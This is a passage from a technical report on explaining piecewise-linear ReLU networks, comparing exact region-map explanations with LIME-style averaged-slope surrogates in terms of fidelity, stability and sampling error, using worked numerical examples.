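For a linear model, d is zero and the theorem sets no limit. Han and colleagues base a minimum requirement on this case, which they call model recovery. It requires a method that explains models with linear functions to return the model itself when the model is linear. Gradients and C-LIME both meet this requirement, so it can't be used to choose between them. LIME with zero-or-one features doesn't meet it when the model's inputs are continuous, as the binned coefficients showed.

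### Scoring slopes instead of outputs

One might expect the region map to do better if we judged an explanation by its slopes. Han and colleagues define a gradient-matching loss that does this,

E[‖∇f(u) − w‖²],

where u is a random sample from the neighbourhood and w holds the explanation's slopes. The averaged slope b minimises this loss. For any other slopes, the loss splits into two parts:

E[‖∇f(u) − w‖²] = E[‖∇f(u) − b‖²] + ‖w − b‖².

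An explanation's loss is the variance of the network's own slopes across the neighbourhood, which no linear explanation can remove, plus the squared distance between the explanation's slope and the averaged slope. At σ = 1, the region map of (1, 0.5) has a loss of 3.09, of which the variance accounts for 1.56 and the squared distance, 1.23², for 1.52. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

The region map therefore also does worse when we compare slopes instead of outputs, even though its slopes are exact. The gap is again 1.52 because σ is 1.

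The loss also does not depend on the intercept, since adding a constant to a function leaves its slopes unchanged. Han and colleagues suggest using the network's output at the zero input as the intercept. This is correct for a linear model, but in the example it would lower the prediction at (1, 0.5) from 1.10 to 0.88, further from the true value of 1.5.

### OpenBox and LIME on the same images

Chu and colleagues compared their method, OpenBox, with LIME on two tasks, telling ankle boots from bags and telling coats from pullovers, using 600 test images for each. They used a sample because LIME was too slow to explain every test image within 24 hours. For each image, they compared the network's predicted probability with the probability each explanation gives.

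OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image. LIME's differed somewhat from the network's on boots and bags, and greatly on coats and pullovers. Some of LIME's predictions were below 0 or above 1.

The algebra guarantees OpenBox's perfect score, and the comparison with LIME is also uneven. OpenBox passes its affine function through softmax before the comparison, whereas LIME fits a straight line directly to the probability. A line can leave the range from 0 to 1 even within one region. In the example, the probability at (1, 0.5) is 0.818 and its exact slope in x₁ is 0.149. Increasing x₁ to 2.5 stays within the region, but the line gives 1.04 there and the true probability is 0.953. Chu and colleagues would have needed to fit LIME to the logit as well to test the effect of averaging across regions.

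Chu and colleagues attribute LIME's poor result on coats and pullovers to the two being harder to distinguish, which makes the decision boundary more complicated. But the network for this task had only 23 activation patterns, compared with 78 for boots and bags. The number of patterns is only a rough guide to how many boundaries between linear regions LIME's samples cross, but if crossing them were the main cause, we would expect LIME to do worse on boots and bags. The sigmoid, LIME's recoding of the features and its default neighbourhood are all possible causes, and Chu and colleagues do not state which LIME settings they used.

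### Changing the features that rank highest

The feature-change test is fairer in one respect, because neither explanation passes it by construction. Chu and colleagues took the same 600 images per task, set the pixels with the largest weights to zero, and recorded the average change in the network's probability and the number of images whose predicted class changed. In both tasks, for any given number of altered pixels, the pixels OpenBox chose had a larger effect on both measures than LIME's.

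These results come from the constrained networks with sparse, non-negative weights. OpenBox's advantage was larger on boots and bags, where nearly all the training images share one region, so it is hard to explain by LIME's samples crossing into other regions. Chu and colleagues attribute this advantage to softmax saturation, because most of the probabilities for this task are very close to 0 or 1, which leaves LIME little variation to fit. If they are right, the test shows the benefit of explaining logits rather than probabilities, and a surrogate fitted to logits might do as well as OpenBox.

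Cong and colleagues ran a similar test on larger networks. In each of 1,000 digit images and 1,000 clothing images, they changed up to 200 of the 784 pixels, one at a time, in order of absolute weight. They set pixels with positive weights to 0 and pixels with negative weights to 1 to reduce the network's confidence in its predicted class. OpenAPI usually did better than the other methods. LIME did worse than most of the gradient-based methods, which use the network's weights.

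This is better evidence for the region map because the changes were so large. Moving 200 pixels to 0 or 1 takes an image far outside the tiny cubes that OpenAPI needed in order to stay within one region. The exact slopes still identified pixels that mattered, which suggests that the slopes of different regions in these networks have much in common. Cong and colleagues did not include C-LIME or SmoothGrad in this test, so it does not show whether averaged slopes would have done better still.

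The choice of replacement values also affects which explanation appears more faithful. In the example at (1, 0.5), the region map gives x₂ a positive weight, so their rule sets x₂ to 0 and the logit falls from 1.5 to 1. C-LIME at σ = 1 gives x₂ a negative weight, so the rule sets x₂ to 1 and the logit rises to 2, although the change was meant to lower it. If the rule replaced negatively weighted features with 2 instead of 1, C-LIME's change would lower the logit to 0, a larger drop than the region map's.

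The rule also penalises any method that reports weights without signs, since the sign determines the replacement. Saliency Maps, which takes the absolute value of each gradient, came last. Cong and colleagues say this is because only a signed method can detect features that count against the predicted class.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of the replacement. For each model, they explained 100 test cases from data on life expectancy by country and on applications for home equity loans. They either set selected features to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. Changing the features that an explanation ranks lowest should hardly affect the prediction. With zeroing, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a related surrogate with different sample weights), occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. With noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were best. The main result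 comes from a network with tanh units, which has no activation regions, but they report the same pattern for ReLU networks trained on the loan data.

These groups differ in whether the method multiplies by the input, not in whether its slopes are exact or averaged. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are in the same group, while the gradient times the input, which uses the exact slopes, is in the group with LIME. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear model's output by the slope times the feature's value, whereas adding noise changes it in proportion to the slope alone. A user of the region map can rank features by slope or by slope times value. By this reasoning, Chu and colleagues put their own method at a disadvantage by ranking pixels by weight, since setting an already black pixel to zero changes nothing, however large its weight.

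### Global features and local boundaries

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that LIME's explanations obscure features that matter only locally in favor of those that matter throughout the data. In a decision tree, for instance, features near the root affect most predictions, while a feature near a leaf may affect only a few. A surrogate whose samples cover the whole range of the data will mostly reflect the features that affect most predictions.

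To measure this, they define local fidelity as the surrogate's accuracy in predicting the classifier's labels on inputs drawn uniformly from a ball around the explained input, with the radius given as a percentage of the distance to the furthest data point. For three inputs in the crescents data, LIME's local fidelity was much worse in small balls than in large ones, as one would expect if LIME had learned the overall shape of the boundary.

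Their alternative, LS (Local Surrogate), first searches outwards from the explained input until it finds a point that the classifier puts in a different class. It then samples uniformly around that point and fits a linear surrogate there. They compared it with LIME on random forests of 200 trees, both at LIME's default kernel width and at a smaller width chosen for each dataset. The scores are AUC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, for balls with a radius of 5%:

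| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, smaller width | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel hardly helped, which fits the earlier finding that LIME's weights discard distant samples but do not add nearby ones. LS did much better, but it changes both the centre and the spread of the samples, so these scores do not show how much each change contributed.

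The results also provide little evidence about region maps. A random forest's exact slopes are zero almost everywhere, so an exact local explanation would have been useless on these models. Local fidelity is also measured on labels, which favours methods that describe the decision boundary. The measure does not work at all in a ball that contains only one class, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge the problem of balls too small to reach the boundary.

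A linear description of the network at the explained input can be quite different from one of the nearest decision boundary. At (2, 0.9), the example network outputs 2.9 and both exact slopes are 1, which suggests lowering both features to bring the logit to zero. But the nearest point where the logit is zero is about (1.36, 2.18), and reaching it means raising x₂ into the band where its slope is −2. The region map is exact at (2, 0.9) but misleading about x₂ for someone who wants the smallest change that alters the class. A surrogate centred on the boundary would give the right directions for that change, though its slope for x₂ would be wrong at (2, 0.9).

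### S-LIME's higher scores

Gaudel and colleagues report that S-LIME, which controls the width through the samples instead of the weights, fits most models better than LIME. Their test includes three well-known neural networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet, of types that Cong and colleagues count as piecewise linear. These are the average R² values:

| Network | Data | S-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
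| AlexNet | MNIST digits | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 photos | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| VGG16 | MNIST digits | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 photos | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| ResNet | FordA time series | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| ResNet | StarlightCurves time series | 0.87 | 0.44 |

They chose the width for each method that gave the highest average R², so the two methods' scores generally refer to different neighbourhoods. A high score is easier to get in a small neighbourhood, because a function with few bends nearby is almost linear there. In the example, C-LIME's R² is 0.97 at σ = 0.25 and 0.72 at σ = 1, but the line fitted at σ = 0.25 has an R² of −0.28 over the wider neighbourhood. The higher score reflects the network being simpler over the smaller neighbourhood, and doesn't measure how well the line describes the larger one.

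A second measure avoids this problem. For models simple enough that the features they use are known, Gaudel and colleagues checked how many of those features each explanation included. For logistic regression on the Compas dataset, S-LIME found all the features the model used, while LIME found 52% on average. On the Diabetes dataset, S-LIME found 100% and LIME found 88%. For decision trees, the two methods were almost equal, at about 65% on Compas and 95% on Diabetes.

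LIME's misses on logistic regression are real failures, but averaging across regions cannot have caused them, because a logistic regression has a single affine logit. The experiments support using R² to choose the width. On the StarlightCurves data, explanations found the largest share of the truly relevant segments at the width where R² was highest. For ResNet, that width varied greatly between inputs. The best values for three time series were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so no single setting would have suited all three.

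### When the region map is the answer key

Some studies score other explanations by their distance from the region map. Cong and colleagues, for example, measured how far each method's slopes were from those of OpenBox. This is the right test for a method that tries to recover exact slopes from queries, but using it to judge explanations in general assumes that the region map is the most faithful one. In the example, C-LIME at σ = 1 would get an error of 1.23 on this test even with unlimited samples, although its prediction error over that neighbourhood is a fifth of the region map's.

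*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption explicit by calling its explanations the ground truth. Its method, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), turns a network with piecewise linear activations into a decision tree that computes the same outputs. The tree branches on whether hidden units are on or off, so each leaf corresponds to an activation pattern and stores its region map. From a leaf, RENTT reports each feature's effect, which is the slope, and its contribution, which is the slope times the feature's value. It can also average these over a region or the whole dataset.

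RENTT builds only the tree branches that the training data reach. Its running time grew roughly with the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, while that of ECDT, an earlier conversion method, grew with the number of hidden units to the power of about 19. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory to convert a network with 10,000 hidden units. A single prediction can be explained without the tree, since backpropagation gives the same slopes, but the tree is useful for examining many regions together.

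One study compared RENTT's feature contributions with those from LIME, BreakDown and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). BreakDown fixes the features one after another and records how the average prediction changes, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The study reports that these methods gave different explanations from RENTT, that the differences grew in more complex cases, and that only RENTT gave the expected result where the correct explanation was known.

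The disagreements alone do not show that the other methods are wrong, partly because the methods measure contributions from different starting points. Suppose a model computes 2x, the average x in the data is 5, and the explained input is 6. RENTT gives a contribution of 12 and an intercept of 0. BreakDown and SHAP start from the average prediction of 10 and give a contribution of 2. Both explanations add up to the output of 12, and averaging across regions cannot cause the difference because the model has only one region. Monke and colleagues recognise that the different intercepts complicate the comparison, and that the result may depend on which meaning of "importance" one prefers.

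The cases with a known answer are better evidence because their standard does not come from RENTT itself. But if the known answer is the rule that generated the data, the network may have learned a slightly different rule, and an explanation faithful to the network should then reflect that difference. Monke and colleagues also ran LIME with its default settings, so LIME's errors may come from its binning or very wide neighbourhood. Comparing RENTT with C-LIME on the same logit, at several widths and on fresh samples, would show how much of the disagreement comes from averaging across regions.

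## Which explanation is more stable

Work on explanations uses "stability" in two senses. Rerun stability means that explaining the same input twice gives the same answer, and input stability means that nearby inputs receive similar explanations. The region map never changes on a rerun, but it can change abruptly when the input crosses a region boundary. C-LIME's slopes vary from run to run, but their expected values change gradually as the input moves.

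Researchers use "stability" both for agreement between explanations when a method is rerun on the same input and for agreement when the input changes slightly. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures the first kind by running LIME several times on one image with different samples and averaging the rank correlation between every pair of explanations. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) defines a stability score for LIME by explaining the same input ten times, but defines the one for SHAP by slightly changing the input. Users cannot compare these two scores, even though they have the same name and scale, because they measure different kinds of stability.

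Concern about input stability goes back at least to 2018, when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. They proposed ways to measure this stability and found that common methods scored poorly, as Patel recounts in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026).

### Crossing a boundary

In the example network, moving from (1, 0.9) to (1, 1.1) crosses the boundary at x₂ = 1. The output barely changes, from 1.9 to 1.8, but the exact slope for x₂ goes from 1 to −2. The contribution of x₂ (slope times input) changes even more, from 0.9 to −2.2, and the intercept rises from 0 to 3, which offsets most of that drop.

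The slope for x₁ stays at 1 because the network is continuous. The two region maps agree everywhere on their common boundary, so their slopes along it must be equal, and only the slope at right angles to it can jump. Some boundaries, such as x₁ = 0, cause no jump.

Someone who wants to change an explanation without changing the prediction can look for such boundaries. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou demonstrated this kind of manipulation in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*. As Chu and colleagues summarize it, two inputs that people cannot tell apart, and that receive the same prediction, can be made to have very different explanations. A region map is vulnerable to this when the input lies close to a boundary where the slopes change a lot. The map is still correct on both sides, because the network does respond differently to x₂ at 0.99 and at 1.01. The instability comes from the network's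 slopes, so an exact explanation has to reproduce it.

With σ = 0.5, C-LIME's expected slope for x₂ changes from −0.30 to −0.75 over the same move. The samples around the two inputs mostly overlap, so both slopes average over nearly the same mix of regions. But the averaged slope also changes within a region, falling from 0.48 at x₂ = 0.3 to 0.10 at x₂ = 0.7, while the exact slope stays at 1. Which explanation is more stable therefore depends on whether the two inputs share a region.

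### How fast the averaged slope can change

The overlap between the samples gives a general limit. Let ρₓ be the density of the Gaussian samples around x, and let M be the length of the longest slope vector in any region. A ReLU network has finitely many regions, so M is finite. The difference between the averaged slopes at x and x′ is

b(x) − b(x′) = ∫ ∇f(u) (ρₓ(u) − ρₓ′(u)) du,

so its length is at most M times ∫ |ρₓ(u) − ρₓ′(u)| du. For two Gaussians with the same σ whose centres are a distance δ apart, that integral equals

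2·(2Φ(δ/(2σ)) − 1).

It is 0 when the centres coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. It rises fastest at δ = 0, where its rate is √(2/π)/σ, so it is never more than √(2/π)·δ/σ. Therefore

‖b(x) − b(x′)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · (M/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

The averaged slope is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. That multiple is about 0.80·M/σ, so an adversary who can move the input by only δ can change the averaged slope by at most 0.80·Mδ/σ. No such multiple exists for the region map's slopes if the network bends anywhere, because two inputs on either side of a bend can be arbitrarily close together and still have different slopes.

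We can tighten the limit by subtracting one fixed vector from all the slopes, which leaves the difference between two averages unchanged. M can then be the radius of any ball that contains the slopes of all the regions. In the example, the slope for x₁ is always 1 and the slope for x₂ is always within 1.5 of −0.5, so M = 1.5 is enough. For the move from x₂ = 0.9 to x₂ = 1.1, this gives:

| Explanation | Slope for x₂ at 0.9 | Slope for x₂ at 1.1 | Change | Largest change allowed |
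|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region map | 1 | −2 | 3.00 | no limit |
| Averaged slope, σ = 0.1 | 0.52 | −1.52 | 2.05 | 2.39 |
| Averaged slope, σ = 0.25 | −0.03 | −0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Averaged slope, σ = 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.75 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Averaged slope, σ = 1 | −0.56 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Averaged slope, σ = 2 | −0.77 | −0.85 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Making the surrogate more stable to input changes near a boundary therefore makes it less faithful at individual points. At σ = 2, the surrogate's slope hardly changes, but it is also negative at x₂ = 0.9, where the exact slope is 1.

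Agarwal and colleagues were the first to prove a result of this kind for a variant of LIME, but their constant, M/(2σ), is too small. For f(x) = |x|, the slope is −1 or 1, so M = 1, and the averaged slope at 0 changes at a rate of 0.80/σ, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.50/σ. The example network also violates the bound. Its longest slope vector, (1, −2), has a length of 2.24, so at σ = 0.5 a move of 0.2 should change the slopes by at most 0.447. The actual change is 0.454, shown as 0.45 in the table.

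A lemma in the paper's appendix is off by a factor of two. It treats ∫ |ρₓ − ρₓ′| as the total variation distance, which is actually half that integral, and then applies Pinsker's inequality, a standard upper bound on the total variation distance. Restoring the factor gives M/σ, which is valid and only slightly looser than 0.80·M/σ. The paper's main conclusions still hold. The averaged slope is Lipschitz, with a constant that grows as σ shrinks and does not depend on the number of features.

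### Why reruns differ

*Regional Explanations* (2026) attributes the differences between LIME's runs to random sampling. Random sampling is necessary for these differences but not sufficient, because when enough samples all come from one region, ordinary least squares returns that region's exact map regardless of which points were drawn.

C-LIME's slopes therefore vary between runs only if the network bends inside the sampling neighbourhood. Let e(u) be the network's output at a sample u minus the prediction of the best-fitting line. With n samples and n large, the variance of the slope for feature j between runs is approximately

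E[(uⱼ − xⱼ)² e(u)²] / (nσ⁴).

If e does not depend on feature j, this simplifies to the line's mean squared error divided by nσ². In the example at (1, 0.5), with σ = 1 and 1,000 samples, the standard deviation between runs is 0.035 for the x₂ slope and 0.020 for the x₁ slope. The x₁ slope varies, even though the network's slope for x₁ is 1 in every region, because a line cannot fit the bends along x₂, and in any finite sample the resulting errors correlate slightly with x₁ by chance. At σ = 0.1, almost every run has all its samples between the two boundaries, and the variation disappears.

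More samples reduce the variation, but they cannot always make a feature's sign or rank stable. At σ ≈ 0.74, the averaged slope for x₂ is zero, so about half the runs give it a positive sign and half a negative one, even with a million samples. Rankings are also unstable when two features have nearly equal coefficients. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) confirms on synthetic data that rankings become more stable as the features' score distributions move apart.

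LIME's standard software adds variation unrelated to regions. With binning on, samples with identical regression inputs get different outputs even from a linear model, so the coefficients change slightly between runs. The ridge penalty can instead remove variation by shrinking all the coefficients to zero, which makes the explanation identical in every run but useless.

Fixing the random seed makes LIME's output repeatable, but it only selects one of the possible explanations and doesn't show how much the others differ.

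### How many samples are enough

SmoothGrad has the same expected slopes as C-LIME but a different sampling error. It averages exact gradients, so in the example it has no error for x₁, and its slope for x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.040 with σ = 1 and 1,000 samples. C-LIME has some error in every slope, even for features the network ignores. If we add 98 ignored features to the example, the typical distance between C-LIME's slope vector and the expected one rises from 0.04 to about 0.2, while SmoothGrad's stays at 0.04.

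Agarwal and colleagues' sample-size bounds reflect this difference. For SmoothGrad, they show that the slopes are within ε of their expected values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ C·(M/ε)²·ln(d/δ),

where d is the number of features and C is an unspecified constant. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples, but the number of features hardly matters. In fact it need not appear at all, since the average of n independent vectors, each no longer than M, has an expected squared error of at most M²/n in any number of dimensions.

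For C-LIME, their bound is

n ≥ C·d·ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)².

The extra factor of d matches the error that C-LIME makes in every slope. The rest of the formula is less informative. It assumes that outputs lie between −1 and 1, which is true of probabilities but not of logits. It also requires infinitely many samples for an input at the origin, where ‖x‖ = 0, although shifting the input and the network by the same amount cannot change C-LIME's slopes. The length of x appears because the proof uses the formula for a line without an intercept.

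The bound also becomes very large as the neighbourhood shrinks. For an input of length 1, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the required number of samples by a million. The bound covers functions with arbitrarily steep changes, whose errors around the best line may not shrink with the neighbourhood. But a ReLU network's slopes are bounded, so its errors shrink at least in proportion to σ, and they are nearly zero once the samples fit inside one region.

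The experiments of Agarwal and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. For each test input, they drew ten neighbours at a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, explained them all with σ = 1, and recorded the largest difference between the explanation of the input and that of a neighbour. Averaged over the test data, this difference came close to zero as the number of samples grew. SmoothGrad's difference levelled off at about 200 samples, sooner than C-LIME's and at a lower value. When they repeated the test on the bankruptcy data with σ² = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, smaller values of σ² needed fewer samples, contrary to their bound. They suspect this is because the bound comes from a worst-case analysis. A version of the same network with 86% accuracy instead of 96% needed more samples.

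These tests used ELU networks, but curvature inside the neighbourhood causes sampling error in the same way as kinks do.

### Separating the input's effect from the noise

Tests like this one mix the two kinds of stability. If we explain x and x′ with independent samples, the expected squared distance between the two fitted slope vectors is approximately

‖b(x) − b(x′)‖² + V(x) + V(x′),

where V is the total variance of the slopes between runs. Even if x and x′ have exactly the same averaged slope, the two explanations will differ. A surrogate can therefore fail a test of input stability only because it used too few samples.

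Patel deals with this by measuring a noise floor, which is how much an explanation changes when only the random seed changes. He trained a random forest to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest. For each of six sets of bands, he explained the predictions for the same 120 people with LIME (5,000 samples, no binning) and with KernelSHAP.

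The change in KernelSHAP's score for age exceeded its noise floor in all six cases, but the change in LIME's raw coefficient for age did so in only two. In the other four, a researcher without the noise floor could have mistaken LIME's ordinary variation for an effect of the age bands. Rerunning LIME also changed its ranking of the features more than adding the bands did. Patel used the same seed for a person with and without the bands, which cancels part of the noise, but calculated the noise floor from runs with different seeds. The comparison is therefore slightly too strict, and LIME may have responded to the bands in more than two cases.

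Patel found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP on random forests, though the settings did not give the two methods equal computation. The size of this gap may not carry over to ReLU networks, because a random forest's output jumps at every split and a line fits it poorly over a wide neighbourhood. Patel also found that the local R² of LIME's surrogate stayed almost constant while its coefficients changed, so a user cannot rely on R² to detect such changes.

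### How much LIME varies in practice

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested three types of classifier on four datasets. In six of the twelve cases, standard LIME listed the same top features on every run. In those six cases, a variant that changed how LIME draws and repairs its samples had an average overlap of only 0.575 between runs. Rerun stability therefore depends heavily on the sampling neighbourhood, even with the same model and data. Coefficients can also differ between runs that list the same top features.

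The number of features also seems to matter. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) explains models that make predictions from traces, which are records of events in a process. For a neural network, LIME was less stable between runs on datasets with longer average traces, with a rank correlation of about −0.66. For XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, the correlation was only −0.16. If longer traces give LIME more features to fit with the same number of samples, the derivation above predicts a decline but does not explain why the two models differ so much.

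The energy study by Nanduri and colleagues is closer to this report's subject because its networks use ReLU. One network has 192 hidden units in two layers and detects faults in a power system from six electrical measurements. The other has 448 units in three layers and predicts the energy use of buildings. Nanduri and colleagues report that LIME's explanations were very consistent across repeated runs for fault detection and more variable for energy use, especially for buildings near the boundaries between building types. They attribute the consistency to an almost linear decision boundary.

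This is what we would expect if bends inside the neighbourhood cause the variation. But the paper describes LIME's stability across reruns only in words. Its scores, 0.998 for fault detection and 0.719 for energy use, are for SHAP's response to small changes in the input, so they are not evidence about LIME.

Users can measure this variation with only a few runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* found that its stability estimates for LIME depended little on the number of runs, although five runs gave somewhat distorted values on one dataset.

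### Neighbouring images

Chu and colleagues tested input stability on the 600 images per task from their comparison of OpenBox with LIME. For each image, they found the nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance and computed the cosine similarity between the two images' explanations, which is 1 when the weights are proportional. OpenBox scored exactly 1 on about half of the images, because these were in the same region as their neighbours and so had the same linear map. LIME's scores were much lower.

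These networks had only ten hidden units, so neighbours often shared a region. This happens far less often in larger networks. Barua and colleagues, for instance, found almost one region per image in their networks for handwritten digits. The perfect score for half of the images therefore depends on the networks being very small and does not generalize to all region maps.

LIME's low scores are also hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues did not measure how much LIME's explanations vary when it is rerun on the same image, and this variation may account for part of the gap between the two methods. They state that LIME scored lower on all images, but their plot can't confirm this because they sorted each method's scores separately. It can only show that LIME's scores were lower overall.

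Cong and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAPI on 1,000 images from each dataset and a network with 484 hidden units. On every model and dataset, OpenAPI had higher similarity than all the other methods, including LIME and three gradient-based methods. Neighbouring images probably had different maps with similar slopes, since identical maps can hardly explain this result in a network with so many units. Similar slopes would also fit the earlier finding that OpenAPI's slopes identified important pixels far outside the explained region.

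OpenAPI's lead over the gradient methods seems puzzling at first, because the gradient of a logit is the region map's slope vector. The difference probably comes from the quantity explained. OpenAPI averages the differences between class c's slopes and those of every other class, with equal weights. The gradient of class c's probability contains the same differences, but weights each one by the other class's probability:

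∇y_c = y_c · Σ y_c′ (A_c − A_c′).

The class probabilities change within a region, so with ten classes, two images in the same region can have probability gradients that point in different directions. Cong and colleagues describe their baselines as derivatives of the prediction and note that gradient methods give different weights to different inputs. If they differentiated the probability, using the baselines to explain logits instead would remove part of OpenAPI's advantage.

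Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the explained one, was the most consistent of the gradient methods. Cong and colleagues attribute its consistency to this averaging, which they say also makes its explanations less accurate. They did not test SmoothGrad or C-LIME, whose averages are centred on the explained image, so their experiment does not show whether those averaged slopes would have been more consistent than exact ones.

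A method can also score well on this test if its explanations barely depend on the input. For instance, with binning off and 100 features, LIME's default neighbourhood gives every input nearly the same expected slopes. Those explanations are excellent by any measure of input stability, but they would not help a user understand what the network does at a particular input.

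## Is averaging across regions a defect or a feature

At (1, 0.5) in the example network, the region map gives x₂ a slope of 1, while C-LIME with σ = 1 gives it a slope of −0.23. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is about what an explanation should contain. Chu and colleagues, who developed OpenBox, and Cong and colleagues, who developed OpenAPI, want the slopes of the map that the network applied. Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced SmoothGrad in 2017, prefer to average slopes over many nearby inputs.

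### The argument that averaging is a defect

The case against averaging has three premises:

1. The network computed the logit for this input with one affine map.
2. The averaged slope mixes in slopes from maps that the network did not apply to this input.
3. An explanation of a prediction should describe only the computation that produced it.

If all three are true, the averaged slope misdescribes the prediction.

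The outputs around an input determine the linear map's slopes there, however the network was built. Two ReLU networks that give the same outputs around that input must have the same slopes there, even if their activation patterns differ.

A more serious objection is that a slope describes how the output would change if the input changed, and a large enough change makes the network apply a different map. Users who read slopes as effects are therefore already asking about other maps. Defenders of the exact map can reply that its contributions, each slope times its feature's value, require no change to the input. Together with the intercept, they add up to the output and so fully account for how the network reached it.

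Such contributions can mislead, even though the arithmetic is right. At (1, 1.5), the example network outputs 1, and the region map x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 splits this into 1 from x₁, −3 from x₂ and 3 from the intercept. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, although the −3 would lead a user to conclude that x₂ strongly lowers it. The intercept comes from the bias of h₄, a unit that is active only because x₂ is above 1. Part of the effect of x₂ therefore appears in the intercept, which seems to belong to no feature.

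Another objection is that the regions are too small to matter. In the image networks of Cong and colleagues, the cubes that OpenAPI needed were typically narrower than the step between two grey levels. They could reply that the exact slopes still identified important pixels when the changes went far beyond the region. But that reply holds only if neighbouring regions have similar slopes, in which case the average across regions would be similar to the exact slopes too.

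Dethise and Canini argue in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* that approximation can leave errors undetected and give attackers an opening. LIME's samples include inputs that never occur in practice, so someone could train a network that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the unrealistic ones LIME generates. An exact explanation of a real applicant's prediction does not depend on those samples. However, someone could manipulate exact slopes by adding ripples to the network's function. The ripples would hardly change the network's outputs but could give its slopes any desired sign at the inputs an auditor is likely to check. They would barely change a slope averaged over many ripples.

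### The argument that averaging is a feature

The case for averaging also has three premises:

1. Users want to know what happens under changes that go beyond the region.
2. The slopes of neighbouring regions fluctuate, so the exact slope does not predict the effect of such changes.
3. The averaged slope gives the best linear prediction over a stated range.

On this view, the average answers the user's question and the region map does not.

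Smilkov and colleagues observed that pictures of an image classifier's gradients look noisy, with scattered pixels highlighted for no apparent reason. They suggested that much of this noise comes from small-scale fluctuations in the gradients that mean little for the classification. Averaging the gradients smooths them out and gives a cleaner picture. The cleaner picture is not necessarily more faithful, since people may prefer it only because it looks more like the object. The better defence of averaging is that, with Gaussian samples, the averaged slope has the smallest prediction error over the neighbourhood.

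An engineer who wants to know whether a tiny disturbance could alter a prediction needs the exact slopes and the distance to the nearest region boundary. But a loan applicant who might pay off a debt or wait two years is asking about a large change, and the exact slopes at her current input may not apply that far away.

Not every network has fluctuating slopes. In one of the constrained networks of Chu and colleagues, a single region held more than 98% of the training images. Günther and colleagues note that image classifiers trained for robustness often have gradients that people can interpret, and that researchers have built accurate classifiers with low curvature. Training a network to have steadier slopes is therefore an alternative to averaging, but it does not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

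The last premise is the weakest. The best linear prediction depends on σ, and changing σ can even reverse its sign. Even the best prediction can be poor, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows. Supporters of averaging can answer that they state the range and report how well the line fits. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues make the opposite complaint in *MASALA*, that a surrogate fitted in a narrow neighbourhood captures irregularities instead of the main trend. Whether a variation in slope is an irregularity or an important effect depends on the function.

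### An absolute value and a zigzag

The function |t| equals ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so a network with two hidden units can compute it. Its slope is −1 below zero and 1 above, so the exact slope at t = 0.1 is 1. With σ = 1, 54% of the samples fall above zero and 46% below, so the averaged slope is 0.08.

Raising t by 1 raises the output from 0.1 to 1.1, and lowering t by 1 raises it to 0.9. The average, 0.08, hides both of these strong effects, so a user who sees it will conclude that t hardly matters. The exact slope shows only the first effect. The region map correctly predicts 1.1 when t rises, but it predicts −0.9 instead of 0.9 when t falls.

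Now consider a zigzag that starts at zero and has slopes alternating between 6 and −4, on pieces 0.1 long. It rises by 0.6 and falls by 0.4, so it gains 0.2 over every 0.2 of distance, a trend of 1. These are the predictions for an increase of 1 in t, with C-LIME at σ = 1:

| Starting point | Output there | Exact slope | True output after the increase | Region map's prediction | Prediction with a slope of 1 |
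|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| t = 0.15 | 0.4 | −4 | 1.4 | −3.6 | 1.4 |

The two inputs are a tenth apart and respond identically to the increase, but their exact slopes have opposite signs. Either slope is misleading for changes much longer than one piece. The average gives the trend only if the neighbourhood covers several pieces. At t = 0.05, the averaged slope falls from 5.5 for σ = 0.025 to 2.9 for σ = 0.05 and 1.05 for σ = 0.1.

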